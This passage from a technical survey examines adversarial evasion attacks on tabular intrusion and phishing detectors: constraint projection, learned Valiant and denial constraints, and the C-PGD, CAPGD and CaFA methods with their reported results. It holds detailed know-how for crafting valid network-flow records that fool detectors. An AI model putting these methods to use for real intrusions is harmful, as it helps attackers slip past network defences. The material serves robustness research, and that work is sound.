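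The language models may also be reacting to text changes in general. With a budget of 0.15 on RT-IoT2022, random changes to the free features fooled LLaMA3-8B 45.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for changes guided by the surrogate. When Li wrote the same records in JSON, random changes did at least as well as guided ones. The budget also had little effect on NSL-KDD, where the average success rate against language models was 27.4% at a budget of 0.01 and 28.9% at 0.5. Part of the measured success therefore seems to come from unstable answers. Any output that didn't match a known label also counted as a misclassification.

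### Correcting rows after an existing attack

Alhussien and colleagues added constraints to existing attacks by running the attack first and then projecting the result onto each constraint in turn. They used four types:

- Mutability constraints fix the protocol, service and connection state.
- Value constraints keep numbers in range and make one-hot columns sum to 1.
- Dependency constraints preserve relations between features, including linear relations estimated by regression.
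- Distribution-preserving constraints keep each numerical feature's mean and standard deviation close to their original values.

A distribution-preserving constraint applies to a set of rows, because a single row has no mean or standard deviation for a feature such as duration. If an attack lengthens half the flows by 1 second and shortens the other half by 1 second, the average duration stays the same even if some rows become invalid. A valid but unusually long flow could shift the average. These constraints help adversarial examples resemble other traffic, which matters if a defender looks for outliers, but they don't determine whether a flow is possible. The regression constraints have a similar weakness, since real flows rarely lie exactly on the fitted line.

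The researchers attacked a neural network with DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, and a decision tree with the black-box attack ZOO. They used two datasets, UNSW-NB15 and IoT-23, the second of which contains traffic from internet-connected devices. The success rates below are for untargeted attacks, which try to make the detector mislabel both benign and malicious rows.

| Attack and dataset | Success before constraints | Success after constraints |
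|---|---|---|
| DeepFool, UNSW-NB15 | 99.99% | at most 0.001% |
| DeepFool, IoT-23 | 95.15% | 34.36% |
| Carlini and Wagner, UNSW-NB15 | 99.30% | 42.20% |

ZOO succeeded on about 20% of UNSW-NB15 rows at its best setting, with or without the constraints.

DeepFool failed almost completely on UNSW-NB15. Chernikova and Oprea saw a similar result when they repaired rows only after an unconstrained attack had finished. DeepFool's rows tend to lie close to the decision boundary, so even a small correction can move them back across it.

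After the correction, only 80.88% of DeepFool's examples and 75.85% of those from Carlini and Wagner's attack passed the validity check, compared with 100% for ZOO. Alhussien and colleagues suggest that outliers in the data and altered relations between features caused the failures. Projecting onto one constraint at a time could also contribute. For example, the algorithm might first set a mean to 660 bytes to match the totals, then lower it to 640 to fit the range in the training data, so that it no longer matches the totals.

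The success rates don't exclude these invalid rows. If the 42.20% and 75.85% for Carlini and Wagner's attack refer to the same rows, between 18.05% and 42.20% of those rows are both misclassified and valid.

Alhussien, Agrawal and Aleroud (2025), in *Augmented Tabular Adversarial Evasion Attacks with Constraint Satisfaction Guarantees*, present a more general method, the Tabular Constraint Guaranteed Evasion algorithm (TCGE). TCGE works with existing attacks and aims to apply the largest perturbation that satisfies every constraint. The constraints can include linear and non-linear relations. They tested it in four domains, with white-box and black-box attacks. They report that it guarantees valid, evasive examples without much extra computing time and outperforms a specialised attack for constrained tables.

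In the invented flow, suppose the maximum packet size is fixed at 640 bytes and an attack tries to add 600 bytes. If the attack also recalculates the mean packet size, the largest valid increase is 400 bytes, which raises the mean to exactly 640. If it changes only the byte count, no increase is valid, because the byte count would no longer match the mean. A larger perturbation also isn't always more evasive, since it can move a row through the region labelled benign and out the other side.

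### Circular formulas and missing information

Recalculation must follow an order in which each formula uses only up-to-date values. In Zhang and colleagues' table, packets per second has to come after the forward and backward rates. No such order exists if an analyst defines mean size as bytes / packets and bytes as mean size × packets.

Suppose an attack raises the invented flow's packet count from 10 to 12. Updating the mean first gives 6,000 bytes and a mean of 500. Updating the bytes first gives 7,200 bytes and a mean of 600. Both rows are consistent, but they describe different traffic, and perhaps only one evades the detector. If the attack updates both features at once from their old values, it gets 7,200 bytes and a mean of 500, which is inconsistent. If it keeps repeating this update, the values alternate between that row and 6,000 bytes with a mean of 600, and never become consistent.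 The analyst has to remove this circular dependency by choosing one of the two features as free.

Other features cannot be calculated from the remaining columns. For example, in a flow of ten 600-byte packets, the packet sizes have a standard deviation of zero. In a flow of five 500-byte packets and five 700-byte packets, the standard deviation is 100 bytes. Both flows have the same packet count, total bytes and mean size, so an attack cannot recalculate the standard deviation from those three values alone.

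Leaving the standard deviation fixed can produce an impossible row. For packet sizes with mean $\mu$, minimum $m$ and maximum $M$, the standard deviation $\sigma$ over all the packets must satisfy

$$\sigma^2 \le (M-\mu)(\mu-m)$$

Suppose the ten packets range from 500 to 700 bytes, with a mean of 600 and a standard deviation of 80. If an attack adds 800 bytes to the total and recalculates only the mean, the mean becomes 680. The largest possible standard deviation is then $\sqrt{20 \times 180} = 60$, so the unchanged value of 80 is impossible. A test that compares only the mean with the total would accept the row.

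In some cases, knowing how the attacker changes the packets supplies the missing information. Padding every packet by the same amount leaves the standard deviation unchanged and raises the minimum, mean and maximum by that amount. Adding one 600-byte packet to the original ten lowers the standard deviation from 80 to about 76.3, which the attacker can calculate from the old count, mean and standard deviation. But if the attacker specifies only that the flow should contain 800 more bytes, they can't calculate the new standard deviation until they decide which packets will carry those bytes.

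## Learning the constraints from data: Valiant's algorithm and denial constraints

Recalculation only works for features whose formulas an analyst knows. An analyst can instead infer constraints from the traffic data, assuming that a combination of values missing from thousands of genuine rows is probably impossible. In 2021, Sheatsley and colleagues used an algorithm by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant to learn such rules. They concluded that constraints make a detector harder to fool, the opposite of the 2020 conclusion drawn from the Adaptive JSMA and its simple co-occurrence rules. In *CaFA* (2024), Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues ran a stronger attack under the same kind of rules and disputed the 2021 conclusion.

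### Deleting the rules that real rows break

Valiant's algorithm starts with every possible rule of a certain form and deletes each one that an observed row breaks. Each rule, called a clause, lists some of each feature's possible values. A row satisfies the clause if at least one of its features has a listed value, and a valid row must satisfy all the remaining clauses. The algorithm doesn't need examples of impossible rows. This suits traffic datasets, which contain none.

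Suppose there are two features: the protocol (TCP or UDP) and the service (SSH for remote logins, DNS for looking up domain names, or NTP for setting clocks). The data contain four combinations: TCP–SSH, TCP–DNS, UDP–DNS and UDP–NTP. A clause must list at least one value of each feature, but not all of them, which gives 12 candidates. For each candidate, the table lists an observed row that breaks it.

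| Services listed | Clause: TCP, or a listed service | Clause: UDP, or a listed service |
|---|---|---|
| SSH | UDP–DNS | TCP–DNS |
| DNS | UDP–NTP | TCP–SSH |
| NTP | UDP–DNS | TCP–SSH |
| SSH, DNS | UDP–NTP | none, so it stays |
| SSH, NTP | UDP–DNS | TCP–DNS |
| DNS, NTP | none, so it stays | TCP–SSH |

The two remaining clauses mean that a UDP row must use DNS or NTP, and a TCP row must use SSH or DNS. Together they forbid only UDP–SSH and TCP–NTP, which is correct for this data.

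The number of candidate clauses grows exponentially with the number of features and values, so Sheatsley and colleagues used only clauses with one value per feature in their experiments. In this example, that leaves the six clauses in the first three lines of the table. The observed rows break all six, so the algorithm would learn no constraints and would accept SSH over UDP. Single-value clauses can rule out more when there are more features, but each one rejects only rows that avoid all its listed values.

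Like the 2020 co-occurrence rules, the method assumes clean data, because one faulty row is enough to delete a correct rule.

### What binning loses

A clause can list a feature's values only if there are a manageable number of them, so Sheatsley and colleagues divided numeric features into bins. They used OPTICS, a clustering algorithm that does not need the number of groups in advance. Each group of nearby values becomes a bin, and clauses list ranges such as "0.25 to 0.50". The whole process took three days on NSL-KDD. Clustering took most of that time, and deleting the broken clauses took three minutes.

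The rules cannot distinguish between two values in the same bin. Suppose the bins that contain the invented flow run from 8 to 12 packets, from 5,000 to 7,000 bytes, and from 500 to 700 bytes for the mean packet size. An attack could change the row from 10 packets, 6,000 bytes and a mean of 600 to 12 packets, 5,000 bytes and a mean of 700, although the correct mean would be 417. Since every value stays in its original bin, the new row satisfies the same clauses as the old one.

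Ben-Tov and colleagues point out that this could matter most for small perturbations, the kind a perturbation budget allows. Narrower bins would detect more errors, but would also add candidate clauses and leave fewer observed rows to test each combination.

### Soundness and completeness

A set of rules is sound if every row it accepts is possible, and complete if it accepts every possible row. Either property is easy to achieve alone. An empty set of rules is complete because it accepts every row, and the full set of candidate clauses is sound because it rejects every row.

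In Valiant's algorithm, the balance depends on how many values each clause lists. Sheatsley and colleagues show this with a grid of two features that have four values each. If we add network labels to their grid, one feature is the connection flag (normal, reset by the client, reset by the server or rejected) and the other is the byte count (zero, small, medium or large). The data contain four combinations: a rejected connection with zero bytes, and each of the other three flags with a large byte count.

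| Values listed per feature | Combinations accepted, out of 16 | Accepted combinations that are not in the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | rejected with a small, medium or large byte count |
| 2 | 5 | rejected with a large byte count |
| 3 | 4 | none |

With one value per feature, the only clause left is "the connection was rejected or the byte count is large". This clause allows a rejected connection with many bytes, which is impossible in NSL-KDD, and rules out a normal connection with few bytes, which is common.

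With three values per feature, the rules accept only the four combinations in the data. Sheatsley and colleagues prove that this happens whenever clauses list all but one of a feature's values. An attacker could then submit only rows, or at least combinations of bins, that are already in the dataset.

They also prove that allowing more values per clause never makes the rules accept more rows. They chose one value per feature to give the attacker as much freedom as possible, and call this the worst case for the defender, but it is the worst case only among rules learned this way. The true constraints could allow rows that even these rules reject, so an attack could succeed more often in practice than under the learned rules.

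### Projecting an altered row with a solver

After an attack has altered a row, the row may break some of the learned rules. Sheatsley and colleagues repair it with the Davis–Putnam–Logemann–Loveland algorithm (DPLL), a standard method for finding values that satisfy a list of logical clauses. DPLL tries a value, works out what it implies for the remaining features, and goes back to try another if it reaches a contradiction. The repair has four steps:

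1. Check the altered row against all the clauses, and stop if it satisfies them.
2. Count how many clauses each feature satisfies with its current value.
3. Free the features with the lowest counts, up to 20% of all features, and hold the others fixed.
4. Run DPLL to find values for the freed features that satisfy every clause.

If DPLL chooses a new bin for a numeric feature, the value moves to the nearer edge of that bin.

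Under the earlier protocol rules, an attack that changes a TCP–SSH row to UDP–SSH breaks the clause "TCP, DNS or NTP". If DPLL can change only the protocol, it has to restore TCP, which undoes the attack. If it can change only the service, it can choose DNS or NTP, but it doesn't check which of them still fools the detector, because the search doesn't use the detector.

Repairing a row after the attack has the same weakness here as in the tests of FENCE and DeepFool. When Simonetto and colleagues used a solver to repair PGD's rows on the CTU-13 botnet data, all the rows became valid but none still fooled the detector. In preliminary experiments, Sheatsley and colleagues tried enforcing the rules at every step. This sometimes confined the search to small regions of valid rows around the original, so they applied the rules only at the end.

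### The Constrained Saliency Projection

PGD changes many features at once, while the solver can repair only a few. Sheatsley and colleagues designed the Constrained Saliency Projection (CSP) to leave less to repair. Like the Adaptive JSMA, it picks the feature with the largest saliency score at each step and can raise or lower it. The score $S_j$ of feature $j$ keeps its sign, which gives the direction:

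$$i = \arg\max_j |S_j|, \qquad x_i \leftarrow x_i + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(S_i)$$

The step size $\alpha$ is 0.01 for numeric features, while categorical features switch completely from one category to another. Unlike the Adaptive JSMA, CSP can return to the same numeric feature many times and move it gradually. DPLL then projects the result.

Both PGD and CSP also had to keep each feature within the range that the row's own class covers in the dataset. For example, if denial-of-service rows have rescaled packet rates between 0.75 and 1, an altered denial-of-service row must stay in that range. This constraint is meant to preserve the attack's purpose when nobody can rebuild the original traffic. It is only a partial safeguard because it checks one feature at a time, so a flow could have a packet rate and a duration that are each typical of its class but together would not overload anything.

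### Results on NSL-KDD

To make learning feasible, Sheatsley and colleagues cut NSL-KDD from 41 features to 11, which lowered the detector's accuracy from 77% to 70%. The remaining features are:

- the connection flag
- bytes in each direction
- whether the source and destination are identical
- the number of compromised conditions
- six rates that describe recent errors and destinations

The reduced data lacks protocol, service and duration, so rules learned from it cannot link SSH to TCP. The cut also removed redundant features, which are often redundant because they are related to others. For instance, the data keeps the share of recent connections to different services but not the closely related share to the same service. An attack on the full table would have to satisfy more relations.

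About half of the roughly 10,000 candidate clauses survived, leaving 5,330 constraints. Sheatsley and colleagues checked some of them by submitting rows with known faults, but this test covers only the rows they tried. Some of the constraints are not laws of networking. For example, one concerned failed connections to a service across many destinations, which occurred almost exclusively in probe attacks.

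The 5,330 constraints come from the full dataset, including the test rows. When the researchers used only the training rows, they got 5,874 constraints, which rejected 401 genuine test rows, or 1.7%. The algorithm would have deleted the additional constraints if it had seen the test rows. Sheatsley and colleagues regard 1.7% as a sign that the rules generalise well, and suggest that a rising rejection rate could warn an operator that traffic patterns have changed.

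After more than 10 iterations, at least 60% of PGD's examples broke the rules on both NSL-KDD and a dataset of phishing websites, and the highest rate was 82%. These rates are so far above 1.7% that most of the rejections are unlikely to have been false alarms, though some could have been, since a row can be unlike anything in the dataset without being impossible. At 10 iterations, at most 10% of CSP's examples broke the rules, and the solver could repair almost all of those.

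Sheatsley and colleagues then measured accuracy after projection and found that the constraints made the detectors more robust. Their headline figure, a recovery of 34 percentage points in accuracy, comes from phishing data, not network traffic. On NSL-KDD, accuracy also rose when PGD ran for many iterations, because it produced more examples that the solver could not repair.

As usual for robust accuracy, examples that the solver could not repair counted as failed attacks. The solver could change at most two of NSL-KDD's 11 features or two of the phishing data's 10, while PGD could change all of them. The solver failed to repair about 40% of PGD's phishing examples. Some of the apparent robustness could therefore come from the limit on the solver, and might disappear with an attack that changed fewer features or a solver that could repair more.

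Accuracy is also an imprecise measure of evasion on NSL-KDD. The detector labels traffic as benign or as one of four types of attack, and any wrong label counts as a success for the attacker. If the detector labels a probe as a denial of service, accuracy falls but the detector still raises an alarm.

### Denial constraints

Ben-Tov and colleagues replaced Valiant's clauses with denial constraints, which database researchers use to find inconsistent records. A denial constraint names a combination of conditions that must not all hold for a pair of rows. One that suits flow records is

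$$\neg\left(x_{\text{packets}} = x'_{\text{packets}} \;\wedge\; x_{\text{bytes}} > x'_{\text{bytes}} \;\wedge\; x_{\text{mean}} \le x'_{\text{mean}}\right)$$

If two flows have the same number of packets and the first has more bytes, its mean packet size must also be larger. The attack checks an altered row $x$ by comparing it with a genuine row $x'$ from the training data, which requires no bins.

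Suppose the genuine row is the invented flow, with 10 packets, 6,000 bytes and a mean of 600. An altered row with 10 packets, 6,600 bytes and a mean of 585 breaks the constraint. With a mean of 630 instead, the altered row passes, although the correct mean is 660. Comparing it with a second genuine row of 10 packets, 6,500 bytes and a mean of 650 would catch the error. Using more genuine rows therefore brings the constraint closer to the exact formula, but an altered row with 11 packets would pass both comparisons.

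The constraints can have exceptions. Livshits, Heidari and Ilyas (2020), in *Approximate Denial Constraints*, give three reasons to tolerate a few violations: the data may contain errors, a useful rule may have rare exceptions, and exact rules tend to be contrived and overfit. CaFA allows a violation rate of up to 1% for each constraint. This prevents a single malformed row from eliminating a good rule, which can happen in Valiant's algorithm.

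CaFA ranks the constraints it finds and keeps the best 5,000, each with one genuine row for comparison. The ranking favours short constraints with broad support in the data and few violations. To measure soundness, Ben-Tov and colleagues took genuine rows that satisfied the learned constraints, altered them to break a constraint they had written by hand, and counted how often the learned constraints rejected the altered rows. Completeness is the share of genuine test rows that satisfy the learned constraints. The results below are for a dataset about a bank's marketing calls.

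| Rules | Number | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant's, one value per feature | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| Denial constraints, small set | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| Denial constraints, chosen set | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| Denial constraints, large set | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

Valiant's algorithm learned 51,000 rules, but they missed more than 90% of the deliberate errors. The chosen denial constraints detected three-quarters of the errors but rejected 11.7% of genuine rows, because the 1% tolerance for each constraint adds up when a row must satisfy 5,000 of them.

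### Rules mined from network traffic

The bank data let us compare the two kinds of rules, but not judge how well either describes traffic. *Making Logic a First-Class Citizen in Generative ML for Networking* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2025) studies rule learning on real network data. Its system, NetNomos, is meant to make generated traffic obey a network's rules, not to attack detectors.

A benchmark of 72 handwritten rules for CIDDS, a dataset of enterprise flow records, was used to test which methods could express them. Denial constraints can express the rule that only TCP flows carry flags, but not the rule that a flow's bytes are at most 65,535 times its packets, because that rule multiplies one feature by a constant before comparing it with another. NetNomos can express both. However, it usually compares one feature with one other feature or with an aggregate such as a sum, so the rule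 mean packet size = bytes / packets would apparently need a function supplied by the analyst.

Some of the 72 rules hold only for the network where the data was recorded. In CIDDS, web traffic always starts from inside the company because of where the researchers recorded it. Mining learns this pattern along with the actual rules of TCP, but an outside attacker has no reason to follow it. If an attack algorithm has to satisfy such a rule, the detector looks more robust than it is.

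Many other mined rules are true of the data but meaningless. NetNomos learned 1,203 rules from CIDDS, and a language model then discarded 1,150 of them. In separate tests, the best version of this filter discarded about a quarter or more of the meaningful rules, though at least 98.1% of the rules it kept were meaningful. Some of the 1,150 were therefore probably worth keeping. Sheatsley and colleagues kept all 5,330 rules that they mined.

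### TabPGD and CaFA's projection

CaFA has three stages: it learns denial constraints, alters the row with an attack called TabPGD, and repairs the result with a solver. TabPGD adapts PGD to the different types of columns in a table. In each iteration, it:

1. calculates the gradient and moves each feature by a fixed fraction of that feature's range
2. rounds whole-number features
3. adds up the gradients for each category over all iterations so far, and switches to the category with the largest total
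4. returns the numeric features to their ranges and to the budget

Ben-Tov and colleagues set the budget in their experiments to a thirtieth of each numeric feature's range. With the ranges used for the invented flow, that allows a change of 1 packet, 2,000 bytes or 0.67 seconds. Changes to categorical features don't count towards this budget.

Scaling the steps matters when the features are in their original units, because a step of 1 would add one byte to a 6,000-byte flow but a whole second to a 2-second flow. If every feature runs from 0 to 1, the scaled step is the same as PGD's ordinary step. The small steps could also be a problem for features that must be whole numbers. Each step is a hundredth of the budget, or about 0.013 packets here, so rounding to the nearest whole number would cancel it every time. The published pseudocode doesn't show how the attack avoids this, although the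 code may.

An optional extension, CWL0, cut the number of altered features by up to half. It runs TabPGD repeatedly and after each run freezes the feature that contributes least, measured by the product of its gradient and its rescaled change. CaFA's valid and successful examples changed 15% to 30% of the features on average.

The last stage uses Z3, a solver that handles numeric comparisons as well as logical clauses. Like Sheatsley and colleagues, Ben-Tov and colleagues let the solver change the features whose values satisfy the fewest constraints, but they use binary search to find the smallest number of features that makes a repair possible, up to half of all features. Extra conditions keep the repaired row within the budget. Projection still undoes some evasions. On the phishing data, it reduced the share of misclassified rows from 94.0% to 63.5% but raised the share both misclassified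 and valid from 47.4% to 58.5%.

The method is still in use. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) chose CaFA for its attacks on tabular data.

### The dispute over robustness

CaFA's evidence comes from three datasets, which describe phishing websites, a bank's marketing calls and adults' incomes, so none of it is about network traffic. The direct comparison with the 2021 results and the 34-point recovery both come from the phishing data. The table shows how each attack performed under Valiant's rules.

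| Attack on the phishing detector | Valid | Valid and misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 2021 results | 60.0% | at most 60.0% |
| CSP, 2021 results | 100% | at most 60.0% |
| The 2021 version of PGD, re-run for CaFA | 89.4% | 32.4% |
| PGD with tuned settings | 100% | 67.1% |
| TabPGD | 100% | 82.5% |
| TabPGD with CWL0 | 100% | 87.6% |

Ben-Tov and colleagues conclude that attacks often succeed even when they must satisfy Valiant's rules. Their setting differs in several details from that of Sheatsley and colleagues, although they describe the two as identical. Their detector had five hidden layers of 128 units each, while the earlier one had a single hidden layer of 20. They formed the bins with a different clustering algorithm, and their solver could change up to half the features instead of a fifth. Because no code was available for the 2021 attack, they wrote their own version, which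 did much worse than the published result. The gap between 87.6% and 60.0% therefore can't be attributed to the difference between the attacks alone.

The last four lines of the table are a fairer comparison because one group ran all four attacks. Their success rate ranges from 32.4% to 87.6%, depending on the attack and its settings. A weak attack could therefore explain much of the robustness that Sheatsley and colleagues attributed to the constraints. Ben-Tov and colleagues credit the improvement mainly to the scaled steps and to repairing fewer features. Repairing fewer features seems the stronger explanation for the 2021 results, since that study's features apparently already ran from 0 to 1.

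This does not show that constraints never protect a detector. Valiant's rules are very permissive, and the same attack did much worse under the stricter denial constraints:

| Dataset | CaFA's success under Valiant's rules | Under denial constraints | Genuine test rows that the denial constraints reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 87.6% | 58.5% | 4.6% |
| Bank | 87.8% | 27.3% | 11.7% |
| Adult | 83.2% | 32.4% | 15.3% |

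Ben-Tov and colleagues also varied the number of denial constraints on the bank data. As the balance of soundness and completeness improved, CaFA's success rate fell from about 78% to 30%. Constraints that detect more errors seem to make valid adversarial examples harder to find. The rules may have wrongly rejected some adversarial examples that were possible rows, though the rejection rates for genuine rows are much smaller than the drops in success.

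The question remains open for network detectors. Neither study ran TabPGD on NSL-KDD, and the 11 features left in that dataset have few of the arithmetic relations that flow records usually have. The weakness that CaFA exposed could easily apply to the NSL-KDD results too, because they relied on the same two attacks and the same limited solver.

Ben-Tov and colleagues also tested whether learned rules lead to examples that someone can build. They took 11 real phishing websites that their detector had caught and tried to edit each site's address and code to match the altered features. At best, they succeeded with about 55% of the sites. Adding the denial constraints gave no improvement over changing as few features as possible. The learned rules included obvious relations, such as a web address having no more digits than characters, but not subtler ones between the proportions of different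 kinds of links.

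## Adding constraint penalties to the gradient: C-PGD and CAPGD

CaFA alters a row first and repairs it afterwards, and the repair can undo the evasion. An attack can instead include the constraints in the quantity it maximises, so that every step balances evasion against validity. In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues built such an attack, constrained projected gradient descent (C-PGD). *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) introduced an improved version, constrained adaptive PGD (CAPGD). Both have a valid success rate of zero on the CTU-13 botnet data, even though an evolutionary search found a valid adversarial example for every row that C-PGD failed on.

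### Turning constraints into penalties

The 2021 paper defines a small language for writing constraints:

$$\text{expression} \;\to\; \text{constant} \;\mid\; \text{feature} \;\mid\; \text{original value} \;\mid\; \text{expression} \oplus \text{expression}$$

$$\text{constraint} \;\to\; \text{expression} \succeq \text{expression} \;\mid\; \text{feature} \in \text{list} \;\mid\; \text{constraint} \wedge \text{constraint} \;\mid\; \text{constraint} \vee \text{constraint}$$

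The first line defines a numeric expression, which can be a constant, a feature's current value, its value in the original row, or two expressions joined by an arithmetic operation $\oplus$ (+, −, × or ÷). The second line defines a constraint. It can compare two expressions, with $\succeq$ standing for any of <, ≤, =, ≠, ≥ and >. It can also require a feature to take one of several listed values, or join two constraints with "and" ($\wedge$) or "or" ($\vee$). The original values are useful for rules about what the attacker can do, such as the CTU-13 rule against reducing the number of connections.

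Each type of constraint has a penalty function, which is zero when the row satisfies the constraint and grows with the size of the violation. In the table, $u$ and $v$ are expressions, and $A$ and $B$ are constraints:

| Constraint | Penalty |
|---|---|
| $u = v$ | $\lvert u - v \rvert$ |
| $u \le v$ | $\max(0, u - v)$ |
| $u < v$ | the same, with a tiny positive number added to $u - v$ |
| $u$ is one of several listed values | the distance from $u$ to the nearest of them |
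| $A$ and $B$ | the sum of their penalties |
| $A$ or $B$ | the smaller of their penalties |

Suppose an attack has altered a row that covers traffic on two ports. Port 80 has 4 packets and 6,400 bytes, port 443 has 10 packets and 2,000 bytes, and the row lists a total of 8,000 bytes.

| Constraint | Calculation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Total bytes = port 80 bytes + port 443 bytes | $\lvert 8{,}000 - 8{,}400 \rvert$ | 400 |
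| Port 80 bytes / packets ≤ 1,500 | $\max(0, 1{,}600 - 1{,}500)$ | 100 |
| Port 443 bytes / packets ≤ 1,500 | $\max(0, 200 - 1{,}500)$ | 0 |

The total penalty is 500. One more byte on port 80 would add 1 to the first penalty and 0.25 to the second, so the attack follows the gradient and removes bytes from that port. Removing 400 of them brings every penalty to zero.

The sum mixes units, since the 400 is in bytes and the 100 is in bytes per packet. If traffic were measured in kilobytes, the same violations would add up to 0.5. The choice of units therefore affects how much weight the penalties have relative to the detector's loss, unless the attack rescales the penalties.

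### How C-PGD searches

C-PGD looks for the change $\delta$ that maximises the detector's loss minus the total penalty, summed over every constraint $\omega$ in the list $\Omega$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \; L(\theta, x+\delta, y) - \sum_{\omega \in \Omega} \text{penalty}(x+\delta, \omega)$$

It takes signed gradient steps like those of PGD, over the mutable features only:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(R\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(\theta, x^t, y) - \textstyle\sum_\omega \nabla\,\text{penalty}(x^t, \omega))\big)\Big)$$

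The gradient includes only the convex penalties, for which moving downhill always leads towards the lowest point. A function $R$ repairs the features involved in the other constraints after each step.

An "or" constraint shows why the distinction matters. In a packet header, the protocol number is 6 for TCP and 17 for UDP. If a row could contain only those two protocols, the penalty for the value 11 would be the smaller of 5 and 6. Its gradient would lead the attack to 6, even if only a UDP row would fool the detector. To reach 17, the attack would first have to increase the penalty.

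In the 2021 formula, the projection $\Pi$ comes after the repair and can break the relations again, as in FENCE.

### When the two gradients conflict

Subtracting penalties doesn't guarantee that the attack finds a valid row. Suppose a row's listed byte total $b$ and its sum over ports $s$, both rescaled, must be equal. The detector uses only $b$, and its loss rises by 0.8 for each unit of $b$. The attack moves each feature by 0.01 in the direction of the combined gradient.

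| Step | Change in $b$ so far | Change in $s$ so far | Combined gradient for $b$ | Combined gradient for $s$ | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.8 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | +0.01 | 0 | 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 | +1 | no |
| 2 | 0 | +0.01 | 0.8 + 1 = +1.8 | −1 | no |
| 3 | +0.01 | 0 | −0.2 | +1 | no |

At the start, the penalty is zero and software normally treats its gradient as zero, so the attack follows the detector's gradient and breaks the constraint. From then on, it alternates between two invalid rows. Raising both features together would keep the row valid and move it towards "benign", but the attack never does this.

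The result depends on the penalty's weight. If its gradient were 0.4 instead of 1, both combined gradients after step 1 would be +0.4. The two features would then rise together, with $b$ always 0.01 above $s$. The row would still be invalid, but a final repair that set $b$ equal to $s$ would make it valid and keep most of the progress.

Repairing $b$ after every step wouldn't help here. The attack would raise $b$ to 0.01, the repair would return it to 0, and the same would happen at the next step. The gradient doesn't include the effect that raising $s$ would have on $b$ through the repair. A masked gradient has the same problem with recalculated features.

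### C-PGD on botnet traffic

Simonetto and colleagues tested C-PGD on a network with hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units, trained on the aggregated CTU-13 features. They attacked all 389 botnet rows in the test set that the network had detected. The features ranged from 0 to 1, and the $L_2$ budget was 4, while the largest possible distance was about 27.5.

The comparison also included PGD alone and PGD followed by Gurobi, a mathematical solver that searched for a valid row near PGD's result and within the budget. A second dataset contained loan applications, with only 10 relations among features. For each attack, the table gives the share of original rows for which it found a valid row within budget, a misclassified row, and a row that was both.

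| Data | Attack | Valid | Misclassified | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTU-13 | PGD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| CTU-13 | PGD, then solver | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| CTU-13 | C-PGD | 0% | 17.57% | 0% |
| Loans | PGD | 0% | 22.20% | 0% |
| Loans | PGD, then solver | 2.43% | 0% | 0% |
| Loans | C-PGD | 61.68% | 22.03% | 9.85% |

The solver's perfect validity on CTU-13 is a modest result. The original row satisfies every constraint and lies within the budget, so a solution always exists, and the solver does not have to find one that evades detection. A solution also exists for every loan, so the solver's failure on most of them shows only that it did not find one.

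On CTU-13, adding the penalties to PGD reduced its misclassifications by more than four-fifths and produced no valid rows. The success rate was still zero after 2,000 iterations, and budgets from 0.5 to 8 gave similar results.

C-PGD did better on loans, but evasion and validity still seem to have conflicted. If they had been independent, about 13.6% of the rows would have met both criteria (61.68% × 22.03%), but 9.85% did. Ben-Tov and colleagues also found C-PGD less successful than CaFA on their datasets.

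Simonetto and colleagues attribute the failure on CTU-13 to its 360 relations. Each relation adds a term to the objective, and the gradients of these terms can point in different or even opposite directions. Researchers have seen similar effects in models that learn several tasks at once. The explanation is plausible, but the 2021 paper doesn't test it.

A defence in the same paper shows how much C-PGD depends on constraints with useful gradients. The defender adds a binary feature that is 1 if exactly one of two existing features is at or above its average. An attack that moves only one of those two features across its average must also flip the new feature, but the rule gives no gradient to guide that change. With such features added to the loan data, C-PGD's success rate fell from 9.85% to zero, while evolutionary search still succeeded on about 80% of rows.

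### What CAPGD changes

CAPGD keeps the combined objective, written here as $L'$, but changes how the attack searches. Each iteration has two parts:

$$z^{k+1} = P\big(x^k + \eta^k \nabla L'(x^k)\big)$$

$$x^{k+1} = R\Big(P\big(x^k + \alpha(z^{k+1} - x^k) + (1-\alpha)(x^k - x^{k-1})\big)\Big)$$

Here $P$ is the projection onto the budget, $\eta^k$ is the step size, $R$ is the repair, and $\alpha$ is 0.75. The first line takes an ordinary gradient step. The second adds three-quarters of that step to a quarter of the previous move, a technique called momentum. Suppose a feature has just risen from 0.20 to 0.30 and the new gradient step would return it to 0.20. CAPGD moves it to 0.30 − 0.075 + 0.025 = 0.25. This dampens alternation like that in the two-feature example.

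The step size also adapts to progress. It starts at twice the budget, and CAPGD halves it at a checkpoint in either of two cases:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised $L'$.
- The best value of $L'$ has not improved since the last checkpoint, and the step size did not change there.

With the 10 iterations used in the experiments, the checkpoints fall at iterations 3 and 5 and then at every iteration.

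The repair applies to equations that have a single feature on the left. In an example from the documentation for TabularBench, a benchmark and software library from the same researchers, the rule is $F_0 = F_1 + F_2$ and the repair changes the row (0, 1, 2) to (3, 1, 2). The published algorithm goes through the equations once in order, so repairing a later one can break an earlier one. Because the repair follows the projection, it can also push a row outside the budget. The next iteration corrects this, but a row that is still outside the budget after the last iteration counts as a failure.

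Finally, CAPGD runs twice, once from the original row and once from a random point within the budget. In the two-feature example with repair, an attack that starts from the original row stays there. If it starts with $b$ at +0.02 and $s$ unchanged, one step brings both to +0.01, which is valid and closer to "benign".

The printed algorithm returns the row with the highest $L'$, which may be invalid. Suppose the search finds a valid, misclassified row with a loss of 2, and later a row with a loss of 6 and a penalty of 1. The second row has the higher score, 5 against 2, so the attack returns it and the validity check rejects it. A test on loan data in *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) is consistent with this trade-off between loss and validity. CAPGD reduced accuracy to 30.8% and PGD to 46.6%, but CAPGD's rows had a larger total of squared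 violations, 157.8 against 29.9. A few rows with very large violations could account for much of that difference.

### Results on four datasets

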